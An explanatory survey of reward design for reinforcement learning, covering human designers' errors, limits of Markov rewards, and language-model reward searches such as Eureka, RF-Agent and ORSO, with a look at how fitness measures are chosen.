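In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 expert practitioners said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. To observe the process, the researchers gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience an hour each with a version of Hungry-Thirsty that had 200-step episodes. More than half were PhD students. Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings and the four reward values, trained agents as they went, and submitted their best combination. Those with the ten best agents won a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with the 6 by 6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4 by 4 one.

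All the available algorithms could learn from F, but 97% of participants replaced it with a more elaborate reward. The researchers then calculated the optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether an agent following it would eat as often as one following the optimal policy for F. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. With the other 16 rewards (53%), even a perfect learner would eat less often than it could in at least some layouts.

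Most of these errors came from judging states one at a time. Most participants (83%) reasoned roughly that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and should get the highest reward, while being both is worst and should get the lowest. One chose −1.0 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1.0 for neither. But the learner adds up rewards over time, so a ranking of states that looks reasonable can still lead to bad behavior. Here, an agent at the water can keep collecting 0.3 per step, while a trip to the food risks a series of −1s on the way back. The optimal policy for this reward is therefore to stay at the water and drink forever.

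Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would stay at the water instead of looking for food. The same person's reward function gave 0.5 for that state, and that reward function failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward works well with the learner used to design it but loses to another reward across a wider range of learners. They used three standard algorithms at fixed settings to retrain agents on all the rewards from the 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a reward they had tried but not chosen beat their final choice by at least 20,000 points with at least one algorithm. One participant had tried a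 reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, but submitted one that scored 1,031.

The 68% probably overstates the problem. Scores were totals over 5,000 training episodes, so a 20,000-point difference amounts to only four well-fed steps per 200-step episode. Each participant's rejected rewards also had several chances to outscore the submitted one, one with each algorithm. A fall from 138,092 to 1,031 is much harder to dismiss. The submitted reward used values as large as 100, while the rejected one had stayed between −0.1 and 1, and those large values may have suited the participant's own settings.

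An automated search that tests every candidate reward with a single learner runs the same risk of choosing one that fails with another learner. Comparisons between algorithms can also mislead if researchers tuned the benchmark's reward with one algorithm, since another may score badly only because it needs a different reward.

### Tasks that no step reward can express

Fitness in Hungry-Thirsty is easy to turn into a reward because each step without hunger adds 1. Other measures cannot be broken down in this way. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that for some tasks no Markov reward exists. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

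In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may move in any of four directions but must never change direction. The designer wants a reward under which the four policies that do this tie for first place and all others do worse. No such reward exists. If one did, always going north would be optimal, so north would be an optimal action in every cell the agent passes through, and the same would hold for east. In a cell that both routes share, either action would be optimal. An agent that starts north and later turns east would therefore get no less reward by turning, so its policy would also be optimal, although the task forbids it.

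A fitness function can evaluate this task by examining a whole rollout and checking that every move was the same. The designer could also add the first move's direction to the state and reward every later move that matches it. This works here because the agent needs to remember only one fact. If the reward had to depend on the entire history, the number of cases would grow rapidly with the length of the episode.

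Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable Markov reward or proves that none exists. It looks for a reward under which every acceptable policy scores higher than any unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. They applied it to random tasks in environments with a handful of states and actions, and in nearly every condition they tried, some of the tasks could not be expressed by any Markov reward. The procedure requires a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and the designer of the cube-lifting arm has neither. Abel and colleagues also proved that even when a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

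The designer needs only one good agent, so the reward doesn't have to count every good policy as a success. Suppose the task is to always move in the same direction. A reward of 1 for every move north trains an agent with perfect fitness, even though it wrongly treats the other three directions as failures. In a finite environment, the designer can single out any fixed policy by giving 1 point for its chosen action in each state and 0 for all others. But to write that reward, she would have to know the right action in every state, which is what she was training the agent to find out.

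## How does a language model search for the best reward?

Search methods before language models each needed a person to narrow the options first. Singh and colleagues could try every combination in Hungry-Thirsty because they had reduced the reward to four numbers and allowed only a coarse set of values for each. With ten numbers and five values for each, there would be almost ten million rewards to test. The gradient method of Sorg and colleagues doesn't test every reward, but the designer has to supply the features, a model of the environment, and a planner whose choices vary smoothly with the reward.

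Genetic programming searches for a reward without fixing its formula in advance. It keeps a population of small programs, alters and recombines them at random, and favours those that produce the fittest agents. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) applied it to Hungry-Thirsty. The evolved reward beat the best one from the exhaustive search because it could use values between the grid points. Adding up to four variables that held random numbers to the inputs slowed evolution only a little. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) suggests that such searches are particularly useful when environments vary or change, or when agents have short lives. A person still had to choose the input variables, and the random edits didn't depend on what those variables meant.

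*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) started from existing hand-written rewards and changed only the weights on their terms. For a simulated humanoid, the four terms covered speed, effort, impacts and staying upright. The system, AutoRL, trained up to 1,000 agents per task, 100 at a time, and used a statistical model of the scores so far to choose the next weights. With one learning algorithm, the best humanoid scored 489% higher than the best one found by tuning the algorithm's settings. The gains on simpler tasks were fairly small.

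Faust and colleagues also had to choose a fitness measure that could guide a search. For a task where the humanoid had to stand up, they used the height it reached, so that the search could detect partial progress. Few agents reached the full height of about 1.4 metres, and many got stuck at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres. A measure that counted only full success would have given an agent that rose to one knee the same score as one that never left the floor.

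### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, let the designer start from a sentence. Their system uses the language model GPT-4 in two stages. In the first, the model describes the requested movement by completing a prepared template. In the second, it turns that description into calls to ready-made reward functions. The resulting reward always has the form

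R = −(w₁ · n₁(r₁) + w₂ · n₂(r₂) + …)

where each r measures how far some quantity is from its target, and n converts the gap into a penalty that is zero when the gap is zero. To make a robot raise its body, for example, r is the current height minus the desired height. The model chooses the desired height and the weight, but a person wrote the term.

A planner repeatedly simulates a short stretch of the future and picks the actions that would earn the most reward. No agent has to be trained on this reward, so the user can watch the robot move at once and ask for corrections. Yu and colleagues used four successive instructions to get a four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk.

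In simulation, the system solved about 90% of 17 tasks, nine for that robot and eight for an arm with a five-fingered hand. A system in which the model combined ready-made movements solved 50% of them. The template also helped, because when the model wrote a reward for opening a drawer without first describing the movement, the reward often depended on the drawer being open but not on the hand reaching the handle.

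But someone must prepare a new template for each type of robot, and the model can only use the terms it is given. Yu and colleagues called writing reward functions from scratch an important next step.

### One round of Eureka

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues released four months later, takes that step. It starts by giving GPT-4 a description of the task, part of the environment's source code and general advice on writing rewards. A script extracts the code that computes the agent's observations and leaves out any existing reward. This keeps the prompt short and hides the simulator's inner workings. The extracted code includes descriptive variable names such as `fingertip_pos` and `goal_rot`. The prompt has no example rewards for similar tasks and no template for the robot.

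The model must return a Python function that computes the total reward and lists each term's value separately. Eureka requests 16 such programs from the same prompt. Some crash, for instance because they use a variable that doesn't exist, but all 16 are unlikely to. If each program had an independent 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash in only about one round in 65,000. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one program in the first round ran without crashing.

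Eureka then trains one policy with each working program, using PPO as the learning algorithm and the settings that the benchmark already used. It measures the fitness F of each trained policy and picks the reward whose policy scores highest. This is the argmax from the reward design problem, taken over at most 16 candidates. Because each candidate gets only one training run, the highest score may be due to luck.

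The winning reward goes back to GPT-4 with what Ma and colleagues call a reward reflection, a text summary that lists the value of each reward term at regular points during training, along with F and episode length. GPT-4 also gets general advice on reading these numbers. If success stays near zero, it should rewrite the whole reward. If a term barely changes, the learner is failing to improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop the term. If one term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it.

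GPT-4 then writes 16 revised programs, and the cycle repeats for five rounds. Ma and colleagues store the best reward from any round, but the prompt includes only the latest round's winner and its summary, so each revision starts from that winner. Suppose the winners of the first three rounds score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. The third round revises the reward that scored 0.5, not the one that scored 0.6, and the search then saves the reward that scored 0.7. Starting from a lower-scoring reward may help the search leave a dead end, but it can also discard a good starting point.

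A search may still use all five rounds to refine a poor first idea, so Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task and kept the best result. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics cards.

### A reward and its revision

One of the searches was for a reward that would make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. In simplified code, the winner of the second round was:

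```python
def reward(speed, height):
    velocity = exp(speed)
    posture = exp(height)
    return velocity + posture
```

Here `height` is the torso's height, and the posture term is meant to keep the humanoid upright. The summary of the training run included ten values for each quantity, and three of each appear below. F is the humanoid's forward speed.

| | First value | Fifth value | Tenth value |
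|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity term | 1.05 | 101.08 | 204.21 |
| Posture term | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Fitness F | −0.05 | 3.20 | 3.67 |

The velocity term grew about 200-fold while the posture term hardly moved. By the end, a small gain in speed was worth more than everything the humanoid could earn for its posture. GPT-4 noted that the posture term was nearly constant and wrote a revision, again simplified here:

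```python
def reward(speed, height, effort):
    velocity = exp(speed / 5)
    posture = exp(height / 10)
    energy = -exp(effort / 5)
    return velocity + posture + energy
```

The divisors make the first two terms grow more slowly, and the new third term penalises large motor commands. Going from rest to a speed of 5 added about 147 to the velocity term under the first reward, but adds only about 1.7 under the second. Rising from a height of 0.2 to 1.2 added 2.1 to the posture term under the first reward and adds about 0.11 under the second. The posture term's size relative to the velocity term has therefore grown from about 1% to 6%. The highest F during training rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

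GPT-4's explanation of an edit can be wrong even when the score improves. In another search, a robot hand had to turn an object to one target orientation after another, and the first winning reward depended only on how close the object was to its target. GPT-4 then added what it described as a penalty for spinning too fast. When the rotation speed exceeds 5, the code subtracts exp(−10 × (speed − 5)). This penalty shrinks as the speed rises, from about 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 to less than 0.0001 at 6, so the hand can avoid it by spinning the object faster.

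The number of targets reached in a row still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. The odd penalty may have helped for some other reason, or the second training run may have gone better by chance. Eureka selects rewards by F alone and does not check whether the code matches the model's description of it.

### How well did it do?

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 types of robot. Nine tasks came with the simulator Isaac Gym and ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid robot run. The other 20, from a benchmark called Dexterity, required a pair of robot hands to do things like throw and catch an object or open a bottle. Both sets of tasks included rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

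Eureka reports that its rewards outperformed the human ones on 83% of the tasks. That figure evidently includes ties, because its detailed results show rewards at or above the human level on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

The second headline figure was an average normalised improvement of 52%. Since F might be a speed in one task and a success rate in another, Ma and colleagues needed a common scale. They computed

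normalised score = (F with the new reward − F with the sparse reward) / |F with the human reward − F with the sparse reward|

where the "sparse" reward is the fitness measure itself, used directly for training. A score of 0 means that the new reward did no better than training on F. A score of 1 means that it matched the human reward, provided that the human reward beat F. Suppose a humanoid reaches a speed of 2 when it trains on F, 4 with the human reward and 5 with Eureka's. The normalised score is (5 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 1.5, an improvement of 50%, although the humanoid runs only 25% faster.

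When the human reward is hardly better than F, the denominator can be tiny and the score very large. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a drawer scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues restricted each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, so that a few tasks would not dominate. But this also means that a reward that did much worse than F would count as zero.

Each fitness value in these comparisons, for the human rewards as well as Eureka's, is the highest score from any checkpoint in a training run, averaged over five runs. A policy that learned a task and later forgot it would therefore still be scored at its best, and a designer who uses the policy from the end of training may see lower scores.

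The human rewards had an advantage because the learner's settings had been tuned for them. But Eureka's final reward was the best of up to 400 programs, all scored with the same F used in the final comparison. The human designers may also have had other aims, such as smooth movement, that didn't count toward F. The results show that an automated search could beat the rewards that came with these benchmarks on the benchmarks' own measures, but not how well a human expert would have done with 400 training runs and the same target.

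Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka with a version of Language to Rewards they had adapted for reinforcement learning. They built many of its ready-made terms from parts of the human rewards, which should have helped it. It did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on complex ones. Overall, it did worse than even the first round of Eureka. Both systems had tested the same number of rewards by then, so Eureka's freedom to write new terms probably explains much of the difference.

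Eureka also worked with different code and a weaker model. In another simulator, MuJoCo, the humanoid's observations came as one unlabelled list of 376 numbers, with a long comment that explained their order. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward reached a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official reward. When GPT-3.5, an older model, replaced GPT-4, Eureka's scores fell but still matched or exceeded the human level on most Isaac Gym tasks.

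Eureka can also start from a human reward by treating it as the best reward from the first round. In one Dexterity task, where two hands had to bring a kettle to a bucket, an agent trained with the human reward succeeded 11% of the time. One round of revision raised this to 91%. On each of the Dexterity tasks chosen for this experiment, starting Eureka from the human reward gave better results than either the human reward alone or an ordinary Eureka search. Ma and colleagues suspect that designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

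### Which parts of the search mattered?

To test whether the training summary helped, Ma and colleagues removed the values of the reward terms and gave GPT-4 only the values of F. The average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger drops for robots with more joints and sensors. This figure averages over the independent searches rather than using the best one, so it reflects what a designer could expect from a single search.

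F measures how well a policy did but doesn't identify which part of the reward was at fault. For the humanoid, F rose from about 0 to 3.67, and that alone wouldn't have revealed that the posture term was having almost no effect. The values of the terms should be even more useful when F is all or nothing, as in nearly all the Dexterity tasks. If every candidate fails, they all have F = 0, but the summary may still show that one reward got the hands to the object. However, Ma and colleagues didn't report this ablation for Dexterity.

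The Eureka paper also tested whether revision was better than writing more first drafts. One version of Eureka generated 32 programs at once, while the standard version generated 16, then revised the best one into 16 more. Both needed 32 training runs, and revision gave better results on both benchmarks. This supports revising after the first round, but the experiment didn't compare a full search of 80 programs with 80 first drafts. Later studies have tested this and other choices in Eureka's design more thoroughly.

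### Spinning a pen

In Eureka's best-known demonstration, a simulated five-fingered hand spins a pen. The hand completes one cycle by turning the pen through a fixed sequence of orientations, and the goal is to complete as many cycles as possible before time runs out.

Ma and colleagues used a curriculum, which means training on an easier task first. They used Eureka to search for a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, then trained a policy with the best reward it found. They continued training the same policy with the same reward, but replaced the random targets with the spinning sequence. The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Policies trained on only the first stage or only the spinning sequence could not complete a single cycle.

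All three policies used Eureka's reward, so the curriculum caused the difference between them. People designed that curriculum, choosing the easier task and the sequence of orientations. Ma and colleagues present pen spinning as a task that manual reward design had not been able to solve, but this comparison doesn't include a hand-written reward with the same curriculum, so it can't show how much of the success was due to the reward.

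### Where the judgement came from

Eureka is a supervised search, guided by the benchmark score F. It uses F to choose the winner of each round and the reward it finally returns, and it includes F in the summary that GPT-4 receives. In all the benchmark tests, the people who built the benchmarks had already decided what should count as a good score and written F as code. Ma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a person's comments replaced the automatic summary, but the 83% and 52% figures come entirely from searches with a ready-made F.

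A good F can make up for a poor task description. In the official description of the Dexterity task DoorCloseInward, the goal is to open a closed door, but its F counts a success when the distance `door_handle_dist` is below 0.5, which presumably means the doors are shut. A reward that followed the description would score badly, and selection would favour one that trained the hands to close the doors.

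The search cannot correct F if F is wrong or incomplete. The kettle task is described as pouring water from the kettle into the bucket, but F checks only that the spout is within 0.05 simulator units of the bucket. The rise from 11% to 91% therefore shows that the hands learned to bring the spout to the bucket. A policy that held the kettle there without tilting it would score the same as one that poured the water.

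## Which ways of searching work better?

Eureka revises only the best reward from the latest round, so it discards what it could have learned from the other candidates and may continue from a worse reward than one it found earlier. It also trains every candidate from scratch for the full number of steps, even when a policy is clearly making no progress. Later systems change one or more of these design choices, and several outperform Eureka by a comfortable margin in their own papers. The differences were much smaller when *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran some of these systems under the same conditions.

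### Remembering more than the last winner

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every reward in a tree, where the children of a reward are revisions of it. A mediocre reward may be two edits away from an excellent one, and a search that revises only winners would never make those edits. RF-Agent chooses what to revise next with Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play Go. Starting at the root, it moves repeatedly to the child with the highest value of

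Q + λ · (√(2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v)

until it reaches a reward that has no revisions yet. Q is a quality score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It reflects the fitness of the reward's trained policy and shifts towards the best score among its revisions. N counts visits, so the square root is large for a branch that the search has neglected. The last term, v, comes from the language model's own estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. It gives the search something to go on when every early candidate has a fitness of zero.

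Suppose the search has visited a parent 20 times, one of its children ten times and another child once. The square root is 0.78 for the first child and 2.47 for the second. If λ is 0.2 and v is the same for both, the search chooses the second child unless its quality is more than 0.34 below the first's. λ shrinks as the search proceeds, so later choices depend more on quality.

The language model then revises the chosen reward in one of five ways. It can change the terms, change only their weights, borrow terms from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason about the sequence of revisions so far, or try a different structure altogether. Gao and colleagues also tried simpler rules for choosing what to revise, including a greedy one, and each did much worse on at least one of three tasks.

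Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *R²E* that reusing one prompt is also a problem. Sixteen answers to the same prompt differ mainly by chance, so a round may contain sixteen variations on one idea. R²E keeps a pool of the five best rewards so far and gives the model three roles. The Explorer looks at two rewards from the pool and proposes terms that they lack. The Guardian makes cautious repairs to the best reward, such as rescaling a term that dominates the others. The Evolver merges two rewards from the pool. In the second round, the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates and the other two roles write two each. By the fifth round, the Explorer writes none and the others write eight each.

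The roles produced different kinds of reward. On a task in which a robot hand turns an object to one target after another, the Explorer's rewards scored 4.9 on average and the Guardian's 18.8. A fixed split between the roles lowered success on a two-handed pen task from 90% to 73%. Enlarging the pool from five rewards to 16 lowered it to 56%, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the model working too often from mediocre examples.

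Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R*, treat the terms of a reward and their weights as separate problems, because a model that picks sensible terms may still guess the weights badly. Their system, R*, shares its name with the optimal reward in the argmax, although it cannot guarantee finding it. To vary the terms, it keeps a population of rewards and moves terms from one to another. To set the weights, the language model writes several small programs that compare two segments of recorded behaviour and vote for the better one. R* keeps the pairs with a clear verdict and adjusts the weights so that the better segment earns more. In the usual formula for this kind of fitting, the probability that segment A is better than segment B is

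P = 1 / (1 + exp(G_B − G_A))

where G is the total reward of a segment. Suppose A earns 8 points for reaching the cube and 5w for lifting it, where w is the weight on lifting, while B earns 10 points for reaching alone. With w = 0.2, the formula gives A only a 27% chance of being the better segment. With w = 0.6, the chance is 73%. P changes smoothly with w, so the fitting can follow a gradient without training another agent. The weights can only be as good as the votes, however, and those come from programs that a language model wrote.

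### How large were the gains?

Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on seven Isaac Gym tasks with 80 candidates per search. Chang and colleagues used the same number of candidates on six of those tasks. Both papers average Eureka's normalised score, on which the human reward scores 1, but unlike Eureka they don't limit each task's score to between 0 and 3.

That omission matters for one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. Agents trained on the human reward succeed only 11% or 12% of the time, and agents trained on F itself almost never do, so the denominator is tiny. As a result, RF-Agent's 79% success rate with GPT-4o becomes a normalised score of 10.7. The last column below shows each average without the cabinet task.

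| Model that wrote the rewards | Search | All tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-Max | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-Max | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3-Max | R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The newer searches still perform better, most clearly on the cabinet task. With Qwen3-Max, R²E opened the cabinet in every test, compared with 82% for RF-Agent and 38% for Eureka. The gains on the other tasks are modest. RF-Agent's lead over Eureka also fell from 0.42 with GPT-4o-mini to 0.15 with the stronger GPT-4o. Switching Eureka to GPT-4o improved its results almost as much as replacing its search with RF-Agent's.

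The strongest evidence for the tree search comes from hard tasks and a weak model. Gao and colleagues gave each method 512 candidate rewards from GPT-4o-mini on ten of the two-handed Dexterity tasks. On three of them (putting an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks), Eureka's rewards reached less than half the human success rate, while RF-Agent's matched or slightly exceeded the human rate.

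### Getting more from each training run

None of these three systems avoids the main expense, which is training a policy for nearly every candidate. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, reuse earlier training. Their system, ROSKA, starts each new policy from a mixture of the best policy so far and a random network:

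θ = α · θ_best + (1 − α) · θ_random

Here θ stands for the network's weights. A plain copy (α = 1) keeps everything the old policy learned, but a network that has settled into one behaviour can adapt to a new reward more slowly than a fresh one. ROSKA briefly trains a few mixtures, fits a statistical model to their scores and uses it to choose α. It also keeps requesting rewards until one beats the best so far, so a bad batch cannot set the search back. Huang and colleagues report an average normalised improvement of 95.3% with 89% of the training data. *Master Skill Learning with Policy-Grounded Synergy of LLM-based Reward Shaping and Exploring* presents PoRSE, a later system that blends policies in the same way and beat both Eureka and ROSKA on most of its tasks.

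With warm starts, a reward in ROSKA only has to improve an agent that earlier rewards have already trained, whereas the argmax requires a reward that can train an agent from the beginning. The final reward might only teach an arm that can already lift the cube to hold it steady. Huang and colleagues consider this an advantage because one reward no longer has to suit every stage of learning. But a designer who wants to train a different robot may need the whole chain of rewards. Scores from different rounds are also harder to compare, because later policies have had more training.

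LaRes, a method catalogued in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, trains a separate agent on each candidate reward at the same time. All the agents store their experience in one replay buffer, a record of past steps. A reward function is code that runs on states and actions, so LaRes can score every stored step under every candidate. If one agent knocks the cube off the table, all the agents can learn from it. This requires a learning algorithm that can use another agent's experience, which rules out PPO, the algorithm Eureka uses. LaRes chooses which agent acts next by Thompson sampling, a rule that favours agents with good results but still tries those whose performance is uncertain. From time to time, the language model rewrites the weaker rewards using the best one as a guide, and their agents restart from the best agent.

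*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) saves training by dropping poor candidate rewards early. Each candidate has its own policy. ORSO trains one policy at a time for about a hundredth of a normal run, measures F, and then decides which policy to train next. The danger is that a reward can look best early on and then stall, as happened when the Lego arm learned to grasp but not to stack.

The most reliable selection rule that Zhang and colleagues tried keeps a running total of how far each candidate falls short of the best possible policy. It stops training a weak candidate once that candidate's total reaches the best candidate's total. They proved a limit on how much training this rule wastes, but only if one candidate always does at least as well as every other after the same amount of training. The proof doesn't cover a reward that starts slowly and later overtakes the rest.

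On six Isaac Gym tasks, with a budget equal to 15 full training runs, ORSO's policies scored 56% higher than those from a search that trained each candidate to the end. By the authors' estimate, ORSO could match the human-designed reward on one graphics card about as quickly as the other search could on as many as eight. On one task, ORSO also found an effective reward among 96 candidates with the same budget, which would have covered only 16% of a run per candidate if split evenly. ORSO needs a fitness score about a hundred times per run, so it would take a lot of labor if a person had to supply each one.

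### Searching over more than rewards

If the cube arm's observations leave out the position of the marker, no reward can teach the arm where to hold the cube. LIMEN therefore searches over observations and rewards together. Each candidate is a program that returns both a reward and the list of numbers the policy will see. LIMEN groups the candidates by the length of that list and the complexity of the program, and keeps the highest-scoring one in each group, so a simple program can supply ideas for later rounds even if a complicated one scores higher.

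*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains the reward writer, whereas the systems above prompt a language model whose weights stay fixed. A trainable proposer writes a reward program, such as a formula that combines ready-made parts, and a policy trains on it with some of the available tasks. The policy's score on the remaining tasks then becomes the proposer's reward. The proposer gradually learns what sort of formula works, but each score requires a complete training run of the policy.

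### The same methods under the same conditions

These systems are hard to rank from their own papers, which use different language models, tasks and budgets. To make them easier to compare, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilds 14 published methods in a single framework, BIRD. BIRD describes each method as a set of choices, such as what goes into the prompt, which candidates are kept and where training starts. Methods that share a choice run the same code for it.

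The main comparison covers Eureka, RF-Agent, R* and three other methods. REvolve breeds rewards in several separate populations, RDA uses a vision-language model's ratings instead of the benchmark score, and CARD trains at most one candidate per round. The 21 tasks come from four suites. Ten are for a robot arm (Meta-World), five are standard control problems (MuJoCo), four have a robot assist a person, for example with feeding (Assistax), and two have a humanoid walk or crawl (HumanoidBench). Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Except for CARD, each search trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds. All the methods used the same learning algorithm within a suite, and the researchers repeated every search five or ten times, depending on the suite.

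REvolve was the strongest method in every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. Neither the tree search in RF-Agent nor the recombined terms in R* had a clear advantage over keeping only the best candidate, as Eureka does.

The common budget may have hurt some methods more than others. Eureka, REvolve and R* normally use 16 candidates per round, and RF-Agent runs for 11 rounds. A tree with 40 rewards gives a search much less to choose from than one with 512. On the 11 tasks outside Meta-World, the supervised methods ranked their candidates by the return under the benchmark's reference reward, but the final comparison used another measure, such as the distance covered. A search could therefore have picked a candidate with a high return and still lost the final comparison.

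BIRD also did not study how much computation the methods use or how to reduce it, so it does not show whether ROSKA and LaRes save computation as intended. The framework includes both, but neither was in the comparison, and ORSO is not among the 14 methods.

### Four choices out of thirty

The same study tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever they applied, and only four clearly helped. The tests used nine tasks from Meta-World and MuJoCo, with five seeds for each combination.

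The first concerns which version of a policy to keep. Training can make a policy worse towards the end, so it helped to save checkpoints and evaluate the one with the highest return under its own candidate reward. Choosing a checkpoint this way needs no access to F, but if the reward has a loophole, the chosen checkpoint may be the one that exploits the loophole most.

Using task success as the fitness measure also helped, presumably because it ranks candidates by the result the designer wants rather than a stand-in for it. The language model did better when it read a summary of the evaluation results before writing a revision, and when it had the last four turns of its conversation as context.

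Several central ideas in the newer systems showed no clear benefit. These include starting from the best earlier policy, breeding rewards in separate populations, keeping 16 survivors, and having the model state its design idea before writing the code. Showing the model the environment's source code didn't clearly help either. These choices may still help on some tasks, since nine tasks are too few to detect a small or uneven effect. One of the four successes could also be due to chance, because even if none of the 30 choices had any real effect, we would expect an average of 0.75 choices to look helpful based on 95% confidence intervals. Still, a recipe that combined the checkpoint rule with several other simple choices outranked all six published methods.

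In BIRD, feedback on individual reward terms had no clear benefit. This seems to contradict Eureka's ablation, in which scores fell when GPT-4 was not given the values of the individual terms. The difference may be due to the language model. Claude Opus 5 may be able to predict from the code that one term will far outweigh another, whereas GPT-4 needed the values. The smaller gap between RF-Agent and Eureka under GPT-4o would fit this explanation, since it also suggests that stronger models need less help from the search.

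The tasks differ too. Eureka's scores fell most for robots with many joints and sensors, and the nine tasks in BIRD's ablations include no humanoids or five-fingered hands. The learners also differ. Eureka used PPO settings tuned by the benchmark's designers, while BIRD used a standard version of PPO at its defaults on these tasks. BIRD didn't vary the model that wrote the rewards, so its results can't separate these explanations. Running both models on both sets of tasks with the same learner would begin to separate them. All of BIRD's tasks involve robot control, so the four helpful choices may not help elsewhere.

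### More candidates or more rounds?

With a fixed number of training runs, a designer can write many first drafts of a reward or revise a few repeatedly. BIRD tested this trade-off with Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks. It compared searches with 1 to 80 candidates per round and recorded the best success rate any candidate reached.

After 16 candidates, results on seven of the ten tasks were about the same whether the search had used one round of 16, 16 rounds of one, or something in between. This is weaker evidence against revision than it sounds, because the published methods had reached their ceiling on six of the ten tasks, which left little room for any arrangement to do better. On three of the other four (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst. On the fourth, pushing an object, it seemed to do better, but the difference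 was within the variation between seeds.

With 80 candidates, revising no longer helped. A single round of 80 first drafts did about as well on average as ten rounds of eight, even on three of the tasks that still had room for improvement. Shrinking or growing the rounds as the search went on also made little difference. For a designer with enough machines, the single round is faster, because all 80 policies can train at once while ten rounds have to run one after another.

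R²E's results suggest that rounds matter more on harder tasks. On the two-handed pen task, one round of 16 candidates led to a success rate of 39%, while five rounds of four led to 60%. Five rounds of eight led to 75%, while three rounds of 16 led to 65% despite using more candidates in total. Part of the advantage of more rounds may come from the roles rather than from revision, since R²E assigns roles only from the second round onwards.

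## Where does the fitness measure come from, and what does it miss?

Every supervised search described so far began with a fitness measure that someone had already written. This measure is usually only a line or two of code, but it determines which reward the search selects.

### What people have used as F

Most published measures check for success, average a speed or average a distance. For a robot arm that opens a cabinet drawer, the Eureka paper by Ma and colleagues uses

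F = 1 if the drawer position is above 0.39, and 0 otherwise

which becomes a success rate when averaged over many test runs. For robots that should run forward, Cardenoso and Caarls use the mean forward speed over n recorded steps:

F = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

For a small drone that should hover at a fixed point, they average its distance d from that point. Smaller is better here, so the fitness is the negative:

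F = −(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Small choices inside these formulas can change which policy wins. Cardenoso and Caarls score the cabinet task by the share of steps on which the drawer is at least 0.35 open. An arm that opens the drawer halfway through the episode and holds it there gets 0.5, while a success check at the end would give it 1. On the Meta-World tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an episode counts as a success if the benchmark's success flag is on for at least one step. An arm that puts an object in place and then knocks it away therefore scores the same as one that leaves it there. In one of Eureka's two-handed tasks, each hand has a block to push, and F gives half a point if only the left block reaches its goal but nothing if only the right one does.

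Some tasks have no natural line between success and failure. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes this about running and hopping robots and scores them by episode return instead. For these tasks, it had to switch off its automatic check for reward hacking, which looks for a high reward with a low success rate. When F is the return under a benchmark's reference reward, it depends on a hand-written dense reward, which can have the same kinds of faults as any other.

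### Measuring a satellite network

In some fields, researchers already routinely measure the quantities that matter. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo, 2026) trains agents to route data through a simulated constellation of 140 satellites, where each satellite chooses which neighbour to send a packet to next. The simulator measures goodput (the amount of data delivered per second), delay, and path stretch (the number of hops a packet took divided by the smallest number possible).

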